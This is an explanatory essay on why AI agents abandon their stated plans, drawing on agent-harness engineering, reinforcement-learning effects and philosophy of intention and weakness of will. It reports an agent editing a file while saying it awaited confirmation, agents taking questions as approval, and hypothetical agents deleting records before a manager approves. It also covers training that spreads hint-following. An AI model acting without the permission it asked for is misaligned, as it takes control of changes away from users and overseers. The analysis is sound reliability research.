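# Why AI Agents Abandon Their Own Plans: Commitment, Impulse and Divided Agency

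## AI agents, their plans and their trained responses

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads its situation, chooses an action such as searching the web or editing a file, sees the result and chooses again. On longer tasks, an agent usually works from a plan, a series of steps that it wrote or that a user gave it. The plan may include points where the agent should stop and ask. Agents sometimes depart from their plans, even when the plan is sound and they can still read it. Engineers treat this as a reliability problem. It also resembles the way people decide to do one thing and then do another, which philosophers and psychologists have long studied.

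*Agent EXECUTING TOOL CALLS within the same turn as permission requests*, a bug report on Google's forum for AI developers, describes one such lapse. It happened in Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in agent, running the model Gemini 3.1 Pro. The user had asked a question about the project. The agent answered, proposed a change to the code, and asked whether it should proceed. Its visible reasoning included the words "Awaiting User Confirmation". But the same message ended with a tool call, a request that the surrounding software carries out, to replace text in a file named PhaseDataAuthoring.cs. The software ran it at once, so the code was changing while the user was still reading the proposal.

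In an apology afterwards, the agent wrote that it had "bundled my explanation and my action together" when it should have stopped after the proposal. The user asked Google for a hard stop, so that awaiting confirmation would end the agent's turn before any tool could run.

This is a single user's report. The agent's explanation is even weaker evidence, because the model generated it after the fact, and language models are good at producing plausible accounts of mistakes. A second user, in the forum thread *Gemini 3 Pro*, complained that the agent had taken a question about its tools as approval of its plan, and someone replied that this was "pretty typical". Two anecdotes cannot show how common the behaviour is. The apology's account of the mechanism is credible, though, because most agent software lets a model ask a question and act in the same message.

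### How training gives a model its habits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, often at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The first half of a message therefore changes the probabilities for the second half but does not commit the model to a particular continuation.

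Those probabilities come from training, which has several stages. In pretraining, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, explain, the model processes up to trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. It adjusts its internal parameters Θ to make the real text as probable as possible, which means maximising the sum

Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ),

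where uᵢ is the token at position i and k is the number of earlier tokens that the model can see. What the model acquires is a very detailed sense of what tends to follow what. Nothing in the sum singles out keeping one's word. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of instructions and good responses, and at this stage it also learns to call tools.

Reinforcement learning comes after that. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, take the procedure apart. The model produces responses to a prompt, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and an update to the parameters makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The reward can come from a second model that imitates human preferences, or from an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. A penalty keeps the model close to where it started. Training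 maximises the average reward r, divided by a constant c, minus a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved. The ideal solution has a simple form:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(r/c).

Suppose a model that has just found a bug edits the code at once 70% of the time and asks first 30% of the time. If editing earns a reward of 1, asking earns 0 and c is 1, reinforcement learning strengthens the existing habit, and in the ideal solution the model edits at once about 86% of the time.

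Clay and colleagues tested how a model's initial chance of producing a behaviour affects whether it can learn that behaviour, by rewarding models only when they produced one exact film quotation. A model that began with about a 3.5% chance of producing the quotation learned to do so after a slow start, but a smaller model that began at about 0.5% never did. Rewards for partial success can teach behaviour that the original model almost never showed, but reward-based training mostly changes how likely a model is to do things it already does.

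It can also strengthen habits that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow an equation from evolutionary biology to describe this. For a trait that an observer can read off the response itself, the change in its average level after one update is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where s is how strongly a response shows the trait and ω is the factor by which the update multiplies that response's probability. If responses with the trait happen to score well, the trait spreads, whether or not it contributed to the score. To test this they trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a hint from a supposed user in each prompt, and rewarded only correct answers. When at least half of the training hints were right, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the test. An agent whose rewarded runs were mostly ones in which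 it pressed on without asking might pick up pressing on in the same way. That is an extrapolation from a very small model doing sums, but the equation itself does not depend on the size of the model.

### From model to agent

On its own, a language model only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a harness, an ordinary program that assembles the text the model reads, runs the tools the model calls and feeds back the results.

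The usual pattern goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which a model alternates between reasoning in words and acting. At step t, the agent has a context cₜ, which contains everything it has observed and done so far, and it selects its next action with probability π(aₜ | cₜ). *ReAct* also counts a piece of language, a "thought", as an action. A thought doesn't change the outside world and only lengthens the context: cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, thought). The paper compares this to a cook thinking that everything is cut and it is time to heat the water. The thought changes nothing in the kitchen, but it makes the next step easier to get right. On a text-based game of household chores, the method beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 percentage points, with only one or two worked examples in its prompt.

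Commercial agents run on much the same loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the version in OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt. If the model outputs a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model outputs a message to the user with no further tool calls. The harness follows these steps without exercising judgement, and GitHub's *The agent loop*, the documentation for a similar product, describes that product's harness as "purely mechanical".

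Anthropic notes in its developer documentation that a single response from its model Claude may contain text, tool calls or both, and that the loop continues for as long as responses contain tool calls. If Antigravity works in a similar way, as the user's account suggests, then after writing "Shall I proceed?" the model could either end the message, which would have handed control to the user, or begin a tool call. In such a loop, the model waits by stopping without a tool call, and writing that it is waiting has no effect on the harness. Developers can configure many harnesses to ask the user before certain tools run, so that waiting no longer depends on the model. By contrast, when GitHub's agent is in its autonomous mode and stops without marking its task complete, the harness inserts a message telling it, "If you were planning, stop planning and start implementing."

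### What the agent can still read

The model keeps no memory from one call to the next, and Van Duijn and colleagues call it a memory-less function. Whatever it should take into account has to be in the text that the harness sends, and that text has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read when it generates its next output. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls fills the window with file contents, error messages and its own earlier reasoning.

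An agent can lose a plan from the start of a task gradually or abruptly. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) reports that models recall information less accurately as the context grows, with a steeper decline in some models than in others. When the context window is nearly full, the harness performs compaction, replacing earlier text with a shorter summary. Anthropic's coding agent has the model write this summary, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs and dropping redundant tool output, and then continues from the summary and the five files it opened most recently. The company warns developers that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost, and advises them to put lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts into every request. A user who types "ask me before you edit anything" only in the first message may find some hours later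 that the agent is working from a summary without that sentence.

### A plan as text and a plan as control flow

Most agents treat the plan no differently from the rest of this text. OpenAI's coding agent has a tool for recording and updating a plan, listed beside the tools for running commands and searching the web. Nothing in the loop that Bolin describes compares the next command with the recorded plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) calls the plan in such systems "only advisory and without enforcement".

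The researchers' experiments with a coding agent show that advice can still affect behavior, but only to a limited extent. The agent's standard instructions contain a four-stage plan for fixing a bug: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it, and check the patch. When the researchers deleted the plan, all four models they tested fixed fewer bugs, so the plan had been helping. But when they moved the patch before the reproduction, one model, Devstral-small, still reproduced the bug first. When they removed the reproduction stage, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often carried it out anyway. The researchers attribute this to workflows the models learned in training. Reproducing a bug before patching it is sound practice, so the habit was arguably better than the altered plans. This is one reason not to count every departure from a plan as a failure.

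Some evidence also comes from models' internal states. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, compared a model's internal states with and without the exchange in which it had stated its plan. In a Llama model, the difference shrank about fourfold after a single action, but a Qwen model did not show the same pattern.

A conventional program keeps to a plan through control flow, the order in which its instructions run, rather than through habit. For example, a script for cleaning up a company's customer records might list the duplicates, email the list to a manager, pause until the manager approves, and then delete the duplicates. The computer cannot reach the deletion until the pause is over.

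Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared two ways of using a plan with the same models. In the first, the model wrote a plan and then worked through an ordinary ReAct loop with the plan in its context. In the second, the model named the kind of plan it wanted, and a fixed piece of code passed the task to a matching program. One of these programs has the model carry out the current step, look at the outcome and revise the remaining steps before going on. With the plan only in the context, between 22% and 45% of runs kept to the declared structure on three of the four sets of tasks, according to the abstract. In the second arrangement, the code enforced the structure. However, the model still chose its output token by token within each step, and the strictest of the programs cannot change its plan when circumstances change.

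### Trained responses and overrides

Now suppose an agent handles the customer records instead of a script. It writes the same plan: list the duplicates, send the list to the manager, and delete the duplicates once the manager agrees. After it makes the list, its context contains the plan, forty duplicate records and a tool for deleting records. If, in its training examples, a list of duplicates nearly always led straight to their removal, then deletion is the agent's trained response. A trained response is the action that an agent's training makes most likely in the present context, whether or not that action follows its plan.

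If the agent deletes the records at this point, it commits an override. The plan was still in force, the agent could still read it, no good reason to change it had come up, and the trained response caused the departure. If the manager had already written back to approve, or if compaction had removed the second step, the same deletion would not be an override. Overrides can be compared to akrasia, the philosophers' term for acting intentionally against one's own judgment of what is best, although whether an agent has such judgments is a separate question.

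The model computes one set of probabilities for the next token, and the text of the plan has already influenced them. On this evidence, then, the plan and the trained response are not two separate mechanisms inside the model. An override means that training favoured another action strongly enough for the model to choose it even with the plan in its context. Much of the time the plan and the trained response match, and the agent does what it planned because training also made that action likely.

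The Antigravity edit looks like an override, because the agent had just written that it was waiting and, by the user's account, no answer had arrived. The report cannot establish the cause, since nobody measured which action the model's training favoured at that moment. An explanation of such cases has to establish what a plan needs, beyond being written down, to count as a commitment, why an agent abandons a plan it can still read, and what could make the agent keep to it.

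## What makes a plan a commitment

Writing a plan down does not bind anyone to it. A person can ignore their own shopping list, and a language model can write "wait for approval" and then proceed without it. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, by the philosopher Michael Bratman (1987), gives the standard account of what else a commitment needs. It treats intentions as parts of larger, unfinished plans.

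### Why limited agents need settled plans

Philosophers before Bratman often explained intention through desire and belief. On that view, when someone raises an arm to hail a cab, their intention consists only of wanting a cab and believing that raising an arm will bring one. Bratman starts from intentions about the future and asks why people bother with them when they could decide everything at the last minute. He gives two main reasons in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, a 1992 article that summarises the theory. Deliberation takes time, and people often have little of it when they need to act, so it helps to do some deliberating in advance. People also need to coordinate with each other and with their own later activities.

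Bratman's example is an intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan is partial because it leaves open how he will get from the hotel to the airport, so he still has to decide that. He could take a limousine in the afternoon, but he has already arranged to meet an old friend then, so he rules it out without weighing it against the other options. He then compares the remaining options, a cab or a bus after the meeting, on speed, convenience and cost.

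Two norms govern this kind of reasoning. Consistency requires that an agent's plans can all succeed together, given what the agent believes, so Bratman can't plan on both the friend and the limousine. Means-end coherence requires the agent to fill in a plan by the time the details matter. On Friday, Bratman can leave open whether to take a cab or a bus. But if by Sunday evening he still intends to catch the flight and hasn't decided how to get to the airport, his plan is incoherent.

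Plans would be of little use if people kept reconsidering them, so Bratman makes resistance to reconsideration a defining feature of intention. Donald Davidson, another philosopher of action, had compared an intention to an interim report, a judgment of what is best on present information that has no special standing once the information changes. Bratman disagrees. He describes someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds at the door that the tickets cost more than expected. If this person reconsidered, they might choose the concert, but reconsidering takes time and can upset other arrangements. When switching would bring too little benefit to justify that time and disruption, it is reasonable to go to the theatre, even though a fresh decision would have favoured the concert.

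Nobody knows what they would gain by reconsidering a plan until they reconsider it. Bratman's solution relies on people's habits of attention, which make some changes stand out and let others pass. Failing to reconsider is reasonable if it comes from a habit that serves the person well in the long run. For humans, he limits this defence to cases where the person didn't deliberate. Someone who plainly sees that another option is better, but sticks to the plan because sticking to plans is generally useful, is engaging in what philosophers call rule-worship. Bratman conjectures that engineers designing the architecture of an artificial planner may not need the same limit.

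### Intentions, desires, beliefs and predictions

A desire doesn't settle what someone will do. Someone can rationally want both to stay for the weekend and to be at home, but can't rationally intend both. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, make the same distinction for software agents. The intentions an agent adopts must be consistent with one another, but its desires need not be.

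An intention is also more than a belief about the future. A person who intends to go to the dentist may be certain that it will hurt without intending the pain. If the visit is painless, the plan has still succeeded, and the person does not try to bring about the pain some other way.

For language models, the important contrast is between commitment and prediction. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, compares predicting that you will lose a match with deciding to throw it. You expect to lose either way, but when you predict, you judge whether you will lose from evidence such as your opponent's skill, whereas when you decide, you settle whether *to* lose based on what you think counts in favour of losing, such as saving your strength.

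Hieronymi also imagines neuroscientists who put a chip in your brain and tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict that you will walk, but the prediction won't make you walk. For you to walk intentionally, the neuroscientists still have to make you decide to. Hieronymi adds that a confident prediction need not interfere with a decision, so one sentence about the future could express both.

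### Commitment in logic

In 1990 two computer scientists, Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, put much of this into formal logic, partly as a specification for artificial agents. Their central idea is the persistent goal, a goal that the agent may drop only under stated conditions. Cohen and Galescu (2023), in *Eva*, who built a dialogue system on the theory, give a definition that shortens to this:

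PGoal(P, Q) = Goal(◊P) ∧ ¬Bel(P) ∧ (E before ¬Goal(◊P)), where the exit condition E = Bel(P) ∨ Bel(□¬P) ∨ ¬Bel(Q)

Goal(…) and Bel(…) stand for what the agent aims at and what it believes. P is what it is trying to bring about, and Q is its reason for trying. The symbol ◊ means "eventually", □ means "always", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The definition has three clauses:

- Goal(◊P): the agent has chosen to aim at futures in which P comes true at some point. These choices have to be consistent with each other, and the agent cannot choose something it believes to be impossible.
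- ¬Bel(P): the agent does not believe that P is true already, so there is still something to do.
- E before ¬Goal(◊P): if the agent ever gives up the goal, one of three things must have happened first. It came to believe that P was true, it came to believe that P would never be true, or it stopped believing Q.

An intention is then a persistent goal to have done something:

Intend(A, Q) = PGoal(Done(A), Q), where A is an action.

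The 1990 version also requires the agent to have believed, just before acting, that it was about to do A, which excludes accidents. Cohen and Galescu omit this condition for simplicity.

Their system, Eva, helps people arrange COVID vaccinations. Suppose a user says yes when Eva offers to book an appointment. P is "Eva has booked the appointment" and Q is "the user wants Eva to book it". Eva aims at P and does not yet believe P, so the first two clauses hold. Then the clinic's website returns an error. Eva doesn't believe it has made the booking, has no reason to think booking is impossible, and still believes the user wants an appointment. None of the exit conditions is met, so Eva must keep the goal, and it tries again.

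Then the user writes, "Never mind, my pharmacy has just done it." Eva no longer believes Q and may drop the goal, along with anything it had adopted for the sake of the booking, such as finding out which date the user prefers.

The simplest form of the theory has no Q, so an agent can drop a goal only if it has achieved it or the goal is impossible. Eva hasn't booked an appointment yet and still could, so it would have to keep trying to book a vaccination for someone who no longer wants it. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, call such an agent "(fanatically) committed". Adding Q avoids this by making the commitment depend on the reason for it. In the 1990 version, the agent had to believe that Q was false before it could drop the goal on those grounds. Cohen and Galescu only require that it no longer believe Q, so Eva could also drop the goal if the user's messages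 left it unsure whether Q was true.

*On Acting Together* extends the theory to shared plans. In one example, driver A is leading driver B until B knows the way home, but A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, which makes his goal impossible. If A had only an individual commitment, he could drop the goal and speed off without telling B. Under a joint commitment, whoever discovers that the goal is achieved or impossible takes on a new commitment to tell the other. By that standard, an agent that has agreed with a user to wait for approval, and then concludes that approval will never come, has to tell the user before going ahead.

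The logic has well-known faults. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, take up several that the computer scientist Munindar Singh had pointed out. Because a persistent goal requires the agent to believe that P is not yet true, an agent that has just rung an alarm cannot intend to ring it again. Creel and colleagues avoid this by tying each intention to an outcome, so the second ring is meant to warn whoever is in earshot by then. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) objects that Cohen and Levesque never analyse the further reasons for which an agent may drop a goal. Q can be anything, so if Q is "I still feel like it", the definition counts a passing whim as a commitment.

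The third clause describes what the agent goes on to do. If Eva drops the booking on Tuesday for no reason, the clause was already false on Monday, so by the definition Eva never had a persistent goal. Read strictly, the logic cannot represent a broken commitment. Bratman's theory can, because it describes what an agent is normally disposed to do and what it rationally ought to do, and an agent may do neither. Describing an override, in which an agent fails to keep a commitment it had, therefore requires Bratman's version.

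### Can deciding create a reason?

If a plan constrains later choices, deciding to do something seems to create a reason to do it. Suppose you have no reason to go for a walk and none to stay in, and you decide to walk. If intentions are reasons, you now have one reason to walk and none against, so you ought to walk. It is hard to believe that people can give themselves obligations just by deciding. This seems even less plausible when the decision is bad, because someone who decided to drive home drunk would gain a reason to find the car keys. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping objection.

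Brunero sorts the replies in *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection*. Mark Schroeder and Christine Korsgaard hold that intending an end gives a person a reason to take the means. T. M. Scanlon and Ruth Chang hold that it does so only as a tie-breaker, when several options each have enough support but none has decisive support. Bratman and John Broome reject both views because they allow bootstrapping. Brunero offers a new version of the objection against both views. Piller (2013) argues in *The Bootstrapping Objection* that the objection fails in every form.

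Broome (2001) says in *Are intentions reasons?* that intentions are not reasons, and explains the pull of a plan as a demand for coherence among an agent's intentions. A drunk driver who intends to drive but doesn't look for the keys is incoherent. Either finding the keys or giving up the intention to drive would restore coherence, and giving up the intention is plainly better.

Intentions do seem to affect which means a person should take, though, as White (2020) argues in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*. Someone who has equally good reasons to holiday in Rome and in Oslo, and has chosen Rome, should book the flight to Rome and not the one to Oslo, even though the case for Oslo is as good as ever. So the reasons for taking a means can't all come directly from the reasons for the end. White also rejects the view that the choice matters only because it makes the trip to Rome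 likely.

Bratman's own reply is pragmatic. He calls intentions "framework reasons" because they affect which options people consider, and he says their authority comes from how much planning in general helps people get what they rationally want. In *How can intentions make actions rational*, Mintoff follows the philosopher David Gauthier in stating a similar condition. It is rational for someone to make a commitment, and later to consider only actions that fit it, if they expect to do better that way than by making no commitment. The toxin puzzle, about intending to do something that will be pointless when the time comes, is a difficult case for this condition.

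In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) later examined what is lost when someone keeps switching plans. He uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and who cannot weigh the two values on a common scale. If he decides to stay and then changes his mind, each choice makes sense by his own values when he makes it. But he has broken the links between his earlier and later intentions, which to that extent weakens his self-governance over time.

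I think Broome's reply is the most useful one for judging an AI agent. If an agent writes a plan to delete customer records without asking, having written the plan does nothing to justify it. When the agent should wait for a manager's approval, the main reason is that the manager has authority over the records, and that reason would hold even if the agent had never said it would wait. Saying so can add an ordinary reason to wait, because a manager who has read "I'll wait for you" may stop watching.

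### Tests for a stated plan

Whether a language model's stated plan is an intention depends partly on how strictly we define "intention". John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought it legitimate to ascribe intentions to a machine when doing so "expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person" (quoted in Creel 2005, *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*). Cohen and Galescu are similarly cautious about Eva. They claim that it behaves as though it had intentions, but take no position on whether it has them.

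Eva at least stores its goals as explicit formulas with exit conditions. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes a similar structure for future agents, which would record the target, when the intention stays in force, when it ends, and which kinds of behaviour it permits. A typical language model agent has only a sentence in its context window, such as "ask the manager before deleting". The sentence usually omits when the instruction lapses, so the model has to infer this each time it reads the sentence.

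Experiments can still test whether such an agent's plans play the roles Bratman describes. One example is the agent cleaning up customer records, which needs the manager's approval before it deletes any duplicates.

To test whether the plan filters options, a researcher could run the model many times from the point where it has finished the list, with and without the plan in its context, and compare how often it deletes the records at once. If the plan lowered that rate from 70% to 40%, it would have some influence, but this would not show filtering. Filtering rules an option out, as Bratman rules out the limousine because of his friend, rather than giving it a lower score. A language model gives every possible output at least a little probability, so its filter can only be approximate, but the rate of immediate deletion with the plan in context should be close to zero.

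Means-end reasoning is easier to check, by leaving the manager's email address out of the task. If the plan is guiding the agent's reasoning, the agent should notice the gap and search for the address without being prompted. A copy of the agent whose plan has no approval step should not search for it.

Persistence must be tested more carefully, because an agent may appear to keep to a plan when it is only following a habit from training, like the bug-reproducing habit of Liu and colleagues' coding agents. To check for this, a researcher can randomly assign the agent one of two equally good plans, such as working through customers by region or by registration date. The researcher then changes something irrelevant, such as a file name or the wording of an error message, and observes whether the agent keeps to its assigned order. If agents are only following habit, those given different plans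 will drift towards the same order.

The last test is how the agent responds when the reason for the plan goes away. Suppose the manager writes that the company is keeping the duplicates for an audit. The agent should drop the deletion and stop asking for approval. If it keeps sending reminders, it is fanatical in Cohen and Levesque's sense. If it also drops the plan when the manager writes about something unrelated, such as the office party, it was only weakly committed to the plan.

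Distinguishing an agent that follows its plan from one whose training happens to favour the same steps requires comparing behaviour with and without the plan, because a record of actions alone can't separate the two. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes an "intention quotient" that an investigator can compute from the record of what an autonomous system did, for instance after an accident. This measure suits questions of responsibility but is less help here because it relies on that record alone.

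Together, the results of Liu and colleagues and of Oota and colleagues suggest that a written plan influences what an agent does but does not determine it.

### Is a stated plan only a prediction?

A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that the model intends anything. The sceptic argues that pretraining teaches a model to predict text, so "I'll wait for your approval" is only a prediction of what a careful assistant would write at that point. The model's next output is another prediction, made from a slightly longer text. On this view, the model never decides whether to wait. The Antigravity agent that wrote "Awaiting User Confirmation" and edited the file in the same message would therefore have made a bad prediction, without breaking any resolve.

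The training objective alone can't settle whether a model's stated plan is a commitment or a prediction. Later training rewards models for results, and *ReAct* showed that the words a model writes can improve the actions that follow. A stated plan therefore helps produce the behaviour, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather. That isn't enough to make the plan a commitment, because some predictions also help bring about what they predict. An investor who forecasts a bank run, for example, may help start one without intending to.

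Hieronymi's distinction suggests a better test, because predictions and decisions are based on different kinds of reasons. A tester could show the model records in which agents like it deleted the duplicates without asking nine times out of ten. If the model's statement that it will wait is a prediction, the statement should change to something like "I will probably delete these before you reply". The tester could then point out something that affects how much waiting matters, such as the fact that nobody can undo the deletion. If the statement expresses an intention, this is the information that should affect it. The test isn't perfect, because sensible people also use predictions about themselves when they decide. An agent that learned of its poor record might reasonably keep its intention to wait and ask someone to lock the delete tool.

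Intentions also differ from predictions in that people who fail to carry one out try again or repair the damage, instead of revising it as they would a mistaken prediction. Suppose an agent deletes a record before getting approval. It might restore the record, tell the manager and hold off on deleting the rest, or it might just rewrite its plan to say that approval was optional. The first response is much harder to explain as prediction, although a sceptic could still say that the model is predicting what a conscientious assistant would do after a mistake.

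If an agent's plans filter its options, prompt it to find means, survive irrelevant changes and end when the reasons for them no longer hold, then they play the role Bratman assigns to intentions, and I think we can call them commitments in a functional sense. None of these tests can show whether anything in the model also *means* to wait, which is a question about minds. An engineer who wants the agent to wait can leave that question open, but anyone who wants to call the agent akratic has to answer it, because akrasia requires a judgment for the agent to act against.

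## Override told apart from revision, forgetting and error

An agent may depart from its plan because a manager approved the change, an instruction was lost, it made a factual mistake, or it received a conflicting order. An investigator has to exclude all of these before calling the departure an override. Philosophers have made similar distinctions for people who act against their own judgment.

### Davidson's three principles

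The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) opens by contrasting ordinary choices with a puzzling one. Jimmy eats chocolate mousse although he judges dry cereal to be healthier, which isn't strange because he evidently thinks the mousse is better overall. Joseph's choice is much harder to understand, because he does one thing while convinced that another is better, all things considered.

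In a 1970 paper on the problem, Donald Davidson calls Joseph's kind of action incontinent. A person acts incontinently in doing b if they do b intentionally, believe they could do a instead, and judge that, all things considered, it would be better to do a. The better option need not be the virtuous one. In one of Davidson's examples, a man in bed remembers that he has not brushed his teeth. He judges it better to stay there, but gets up and brushes them anyway. An agent's override could be just as dutiful, for example if it ran a long set of tests that the user had agreed to skip.

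Davidson found three principles close to self-evident:

- P1: If someone wants to do a more than b, and believes they are free to do either, they will intentionally do a if they intentionally do either.
- P2: If someone judges that it would be better to do a than b, they want to do a more than b.
- P3: There are incontinent actions.

Suppose Joseph judges it better to grade papers than to watch television. P2 implies that he wants to grade papers more, so P1 implies that he will grade papers if he intentionally does either. P1 and P2 therefore seem to imply that nobody intentionally does what they judge to be worse, which contradicts P3.

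Davidson's answer depends on the words "all things considered". He distinguishes a judgment made in the light of certain reasons from an unconditional one:

- conditional: pf(a is better than b, r), meaning that reason r makes a look better than b
- all things considered: pf(a is better than b, e), where e is everything the person takes to be relevant
- unconditional: a is better than b

The judgment based on e is still conditional, and the unconditional judgment does not follow from it by logic. The Encyclopedia compares this to a detective who thinks that all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard but has not concluded that Mustard is guilty. P2 applies only to unconditional judgments. Joseph can therefore hold that everything he knows favours grading, conclude that television is better, and act on that conclusion without contradicting himself. He is still irrational, because he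 breaks what Davidson calls the principle of continence, which tells people to perform the action they judge best on all the available relevant reasons. (Davidson later tried to explain how one mind could do this by dividing it into parts.)

Bratman objected to Davidson with the case of Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine although he needs a clear head in the morning. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Nothing suggests that Sam has stopped short of judging unconditionally that abstaining is best, yet Davidson has to say that he has. Tenenbaum reports that many philosophers reject Davidson's view that the weak-willed person unconditionally judges the worse option to be better, and that some, including Bratman, think a person can act against an unconditional judgment.

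Davidson's distinction between all-things-considered and unconditional judgments is hard to apply to a language model agent. The agent's transcript may list considerations and reach a verdict, which looks like an all-things-considered judgment. But if the agent then does the opposite, the only evidence of a contrary unconditional judgment is the action that judgment was supposed to explain. A stated plan is easier to find in the transcript than a judgment.

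### Acting before deliberating and after it

In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle divides lack of self-control into impetuosity and weakness. Impetuous people follow their emotions because they have not deliberated, while weak people have deliberated but are kept by emotion from standing by their conclusion. He thinks quick and excitable people are especially prone to impetuosity because they do not wait to reason. He adds that some people resist a temptation by seeing it coming and rousing their reasoning in advance, much as people who tickle others first do not get tickled themselves.

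An agent resembles the impetuous person if it meets an error message and issues a delete command without first writing anything about deleting. The Antigravity agent resembles the weak person. Making an agent write a plan before it acts might help the impetuous agent, but the Antigravity agent had already written that it was awaiting confirmation.

Aristotle also denies that everyone who drops a resolution lacks self-control. In *Continence and incontinence not identical with keeping and breaking a resolution*, a later chapter of the same book, he cites Neoptolemus, a character in a play by Sophocles, who let Ulysses persuade him to lie but gave up the plan because he loved the truth. Obstinate people look self-controlled because they stick to their opinions, but they do so even against good arguments, while the self-controlled person resists appetite and yields to reason. We therefore have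 to know why someone abandoned a plan to judge whether they were right to do so.

### Weakness of will without akrasia

The philosopher Richard Holton thinks that philosophers have traditionally treated akrasia and weakness of will as one failure. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), he describes a man who is akratic because he is convinced he ought to give up meat but keeps eating it. If the man has repeatedly vowed to stop and keeps giving in to rare steaks, he is also weak-willed. If he cheerfully admits that he never intended to stop, he is inconsistent, perhaps culpably so, but people would not ordinarily call him weak-willed.

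For Holton, weakness of will is the unreasonable revision of a resolution in response to the inclinations it was meant to defeat. A resolution is an intention formed partly to defeat inclinations the person expects to have later, such as a decision in the morning to work that evening, made knowing how attractive other things will look by then. Revising a resolution is sometimes reasonable. If a person resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and is desperately thirsty after one, it would be stubborn to continue. Someone who switches restaurants on a whim has made no resolution, and so is fickle rather than weak-willed.

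Holton describes three ways in which temptation can defeat a resolution once a person reopens the question:

- It can overwhelm their judgment, so that they do what they still think is worse.
- It can corrupt their judgment, so that they do what now seems best but would not have seemed best in a cooler moment.
- It can move them so quickly that they never finish judging.

Only the first is plainly akratic. In the second, the person's judgment has shifted, and they act in line with it. Alison McIntyre, whose work the Encyclopedia summarises, calls this rationalising. She points out that if akrasia is always gravely irrational, people can escape the charge just by persuading themselves that they were right to give in. She thinks it is usually better to give in knowingly than to rationalise.

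Others dispute Holton's account. Radoilska argues in *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will* that akrasia is the more basic failure and that Holton's weakness of will is best understood as an unsuccessful attempt to deal with it. *What in the world is weakness of will?* reports experiments on the ordinary concept and concludes that Holton's earlier definition was not quite right. People seem to apply the phrase based on a cluster of factors, no single one of which is required. These disputes concern what people mean by "weakness of will", and Holton's distinction is useful for agents whichever side is right.

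Plans need not rest on a judgment of what is best. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) explains that people often choose when they are indifferent between the options or lack time to work out which is best. For example, an agent may plan to work through customers by region without judging that order to be better than going by registration date. If it overrides that plan, it may not be violating any judgment. In this respect override is closer to Holton's weakness of will than to akrasia. It is broader than weakness of will, though, because the agent need not have made its plan in order to resist anything.

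### A test for departures from a plan

Suppose the agent cleaning up customer records deletes the duplicates without waiting for the manager's answer. The table lists the possible explanations.

| Explanation | What might have happened | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the plan | Compaction dropped the approval step | The text that the model read before deleting lacks the step |
| Factual error | The agent took the live database for a disposable copy | The deletion would have fitted the plan if the belief had been true, and the agent waits once someone corrects it |
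| Conflicting instructions | A director told the agent to finish by noon and contact nobody | The agent could read both orders, and it waits if a tester removes the director's |
| Justified revision | The manager had allowed deletion if duplicates began charging customers twice, and they did | The reason came before the deletion, and the manager would accept it |
| Insincere plan | The agent wrote an approval step only because a template had a space for one | Changing or removing the step makes no difference anywhere in the agent's work |
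| Override | A list of duplicates triggered a habit of deleting them | The evidence excludes the other explanations, and the agent waits when the same records appear in a form that its training did not link to deletion |

An investigator should first check whether the planned step was in the model's context, since an agent cannot override a step it could not read. Factual errors need more care because they may explain only part of what happened. If the plan was to ask before deleting *anything*, an agent that deletes something it believes is a worthless copy has still skipped the approval step.

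Justified revision is the easiest explanation to fake, since a language model can write a reason for almost anything. One check is whether the reason is new. If an agent cites a deadline it already knew about when it made the plan, that deadline doesn't justify changing the plan. Another check is to show the plan and the supposed reason to a fresh copy of the model that isn't partway through the task. If the copy would keep to the plan, the original agent's judgment has probably shifted in the way Holton describes.

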